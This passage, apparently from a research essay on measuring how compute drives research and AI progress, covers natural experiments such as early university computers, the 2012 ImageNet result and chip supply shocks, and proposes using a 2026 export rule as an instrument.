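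In the physical sciences, output in the more exposed subjects rose by about 15 per cent relative to the less exposed ones after ten years. Citations per paper were about 22 per cent higher within a decade. The first stage is convincing because papers that mention computers appeared immediately after a university installed a computer and reached about 10 per cent of its output within ten years. Until the late 1960s, researchers could rarely use a computer outside their own university.

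The exclusion restriction is also more plausible than for most of the other events. Manufacturers' donations and special grants often paid for the machines, so a university did not necessarily have more money for other research when it got one. But if funders favoured universities where calculation-heavy research was already about to grow, the triple-difference estimate would include some of that growth. Computing centres probably also brought programmers and training, so the estimate would measure the effect of the whole centre.

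The study does not show how much frontier AI companies would gain from doubling their research compute. ENIAC, completed in 1946, was about 1,000 times faster than its mechanical predecessors, and researchers already had many problems that needed such a machine. Researchers who already have thousands of chips may gain much less from additional ones. If universities received AI clusters at different times, though, analysts could reuse the design by comparing compute-intensive subjects with theoretical ones.

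In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) treated a result in the 2012 ImageNet contest as a shock. The contest tested how well programs recognise objects in photographs, and the winners showed that deep neural networks trained on GPUs performed much better than other methods. AI researchers soon needed far more compute. Ahmed and Wahed used data from other computer science conferences to estimate how publishing at AI conferences would have developed without the shock.

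They found that large technology firms published 44 more papers a year per AI conference than that estimate. Universities in the top 50 published 40 more, while those ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer. The researchers analysed the papers' wording and concluded that unequal access to compute explains part of the growing gap between large firms and lower-ranked universities.

Ahmed and Wahed argue that the ImageNet result was exogenous because nobody had expected it. This makes its timing unrelated to earlier plans, but it could still have affected research in ways other than through compute. The result was also an algorithmic advance, since it showed researchers a better way to use GPUs. It also increased demand for specialists and large datasets, which technology firms could more easily afford.

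The result therefore cannot be an instrument for the compute slope. But Ahmed and Wahed were studying who publishes AI research, and the combined effect of the event is still of interest for that question.

### Later effects on algorithms

A shock to chip supply would be hard to interpret even if it hit companies at random. A shortage usually reduces research compute as well as training compute, so later models are worse both because they are trained with less compute and because algorithms have improved more slowly. The lottery over finished recipes avoids this problem.

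The bias grows with time. Suppose two groups of companies start with equal compute and equally good algorithms, and then one group can no longer buy chips. The other group's training and research compute both grow fourfold a year, and its algorithms improve 2.7-fold a year. As in the earlier trial example, the elasticity of algorithmic progress with respect to research compute is 0.3. The true compute slope is 5.05.

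| Time since supply stopped | Ratio of training compute | Ratio of algorithmic quality | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.4x | 1.01x | 5.2 |
| 1 year | 4x | 1.2x | 5.7 |
| 2 years | 16x | 1.9x | 6.2 |

The estimate is nearly right after three months, when the groups' algorithms have hardly diverged. But their compute has hardly diverged either, so their scores differ by only about 1.8 points. If models differ by a standard deviation of 4 points for other reasons, detecting that gap would take about 80 models in each group. After a year, about five models in each group would be enough, but the slope would be 13 per cent too steep. Scale-dependent improvements could increase the bias, since the group with less compute would gain less from the same new algorithm.

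Short windows also have the problem that many models released soon after a shock will have been trained mostly before it. Unemployment Labs estimates that the Chinese training runs on Blackwell chips mostly lasted two to three months.

Company records could help by showing when developers settled on a training recipe and how much compute they planned to use. Suppose a company fixes its recipe in March and plans to train on 3,000 chips, but a customs delay leaves it with 2,000 for the same training period. The delay cannot have affected the March recipe, though the records would have to show whether the company changed it after learning about the delay. With many such cases, an analyst could use the delays as an instrument, provided that customs officers did not treat some kinds of developer differently.

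With separate records of training and research compute, an analyst could measure how much a shock affected each. But if the shock always changed both in the same proportion, the analyst could not separate their effects on performance using that shock alone. The analyst would need another shock that mainly affected one of them, such as a delay to a large cluster reserved for final training runs.

The November 2026 rule may provide a better test than the earlier export controls. It covers data centres abroad that give Chinese-headquartered companies the computing power of more than about 750 H100 chips. Operators that already do so must obtain a licence within 90 days after the rule takes effect or face restrictions on future chip exports, according to The Vanguard USA. The rule should affect Chinese developers that rent computing power abroad more than those that own chips in China, so an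 analyst could compare companies within the same country.

The analyst would need to know how much each company rented before the announcement, since companies could use the 90 days to move their work elsewhere. Companies that rent abroad may also have been improving at a different rate from the others, and records from before November could help check this. If the rule works, the first comparisons could come from models that companies had designed but not yet trained when it took effect.
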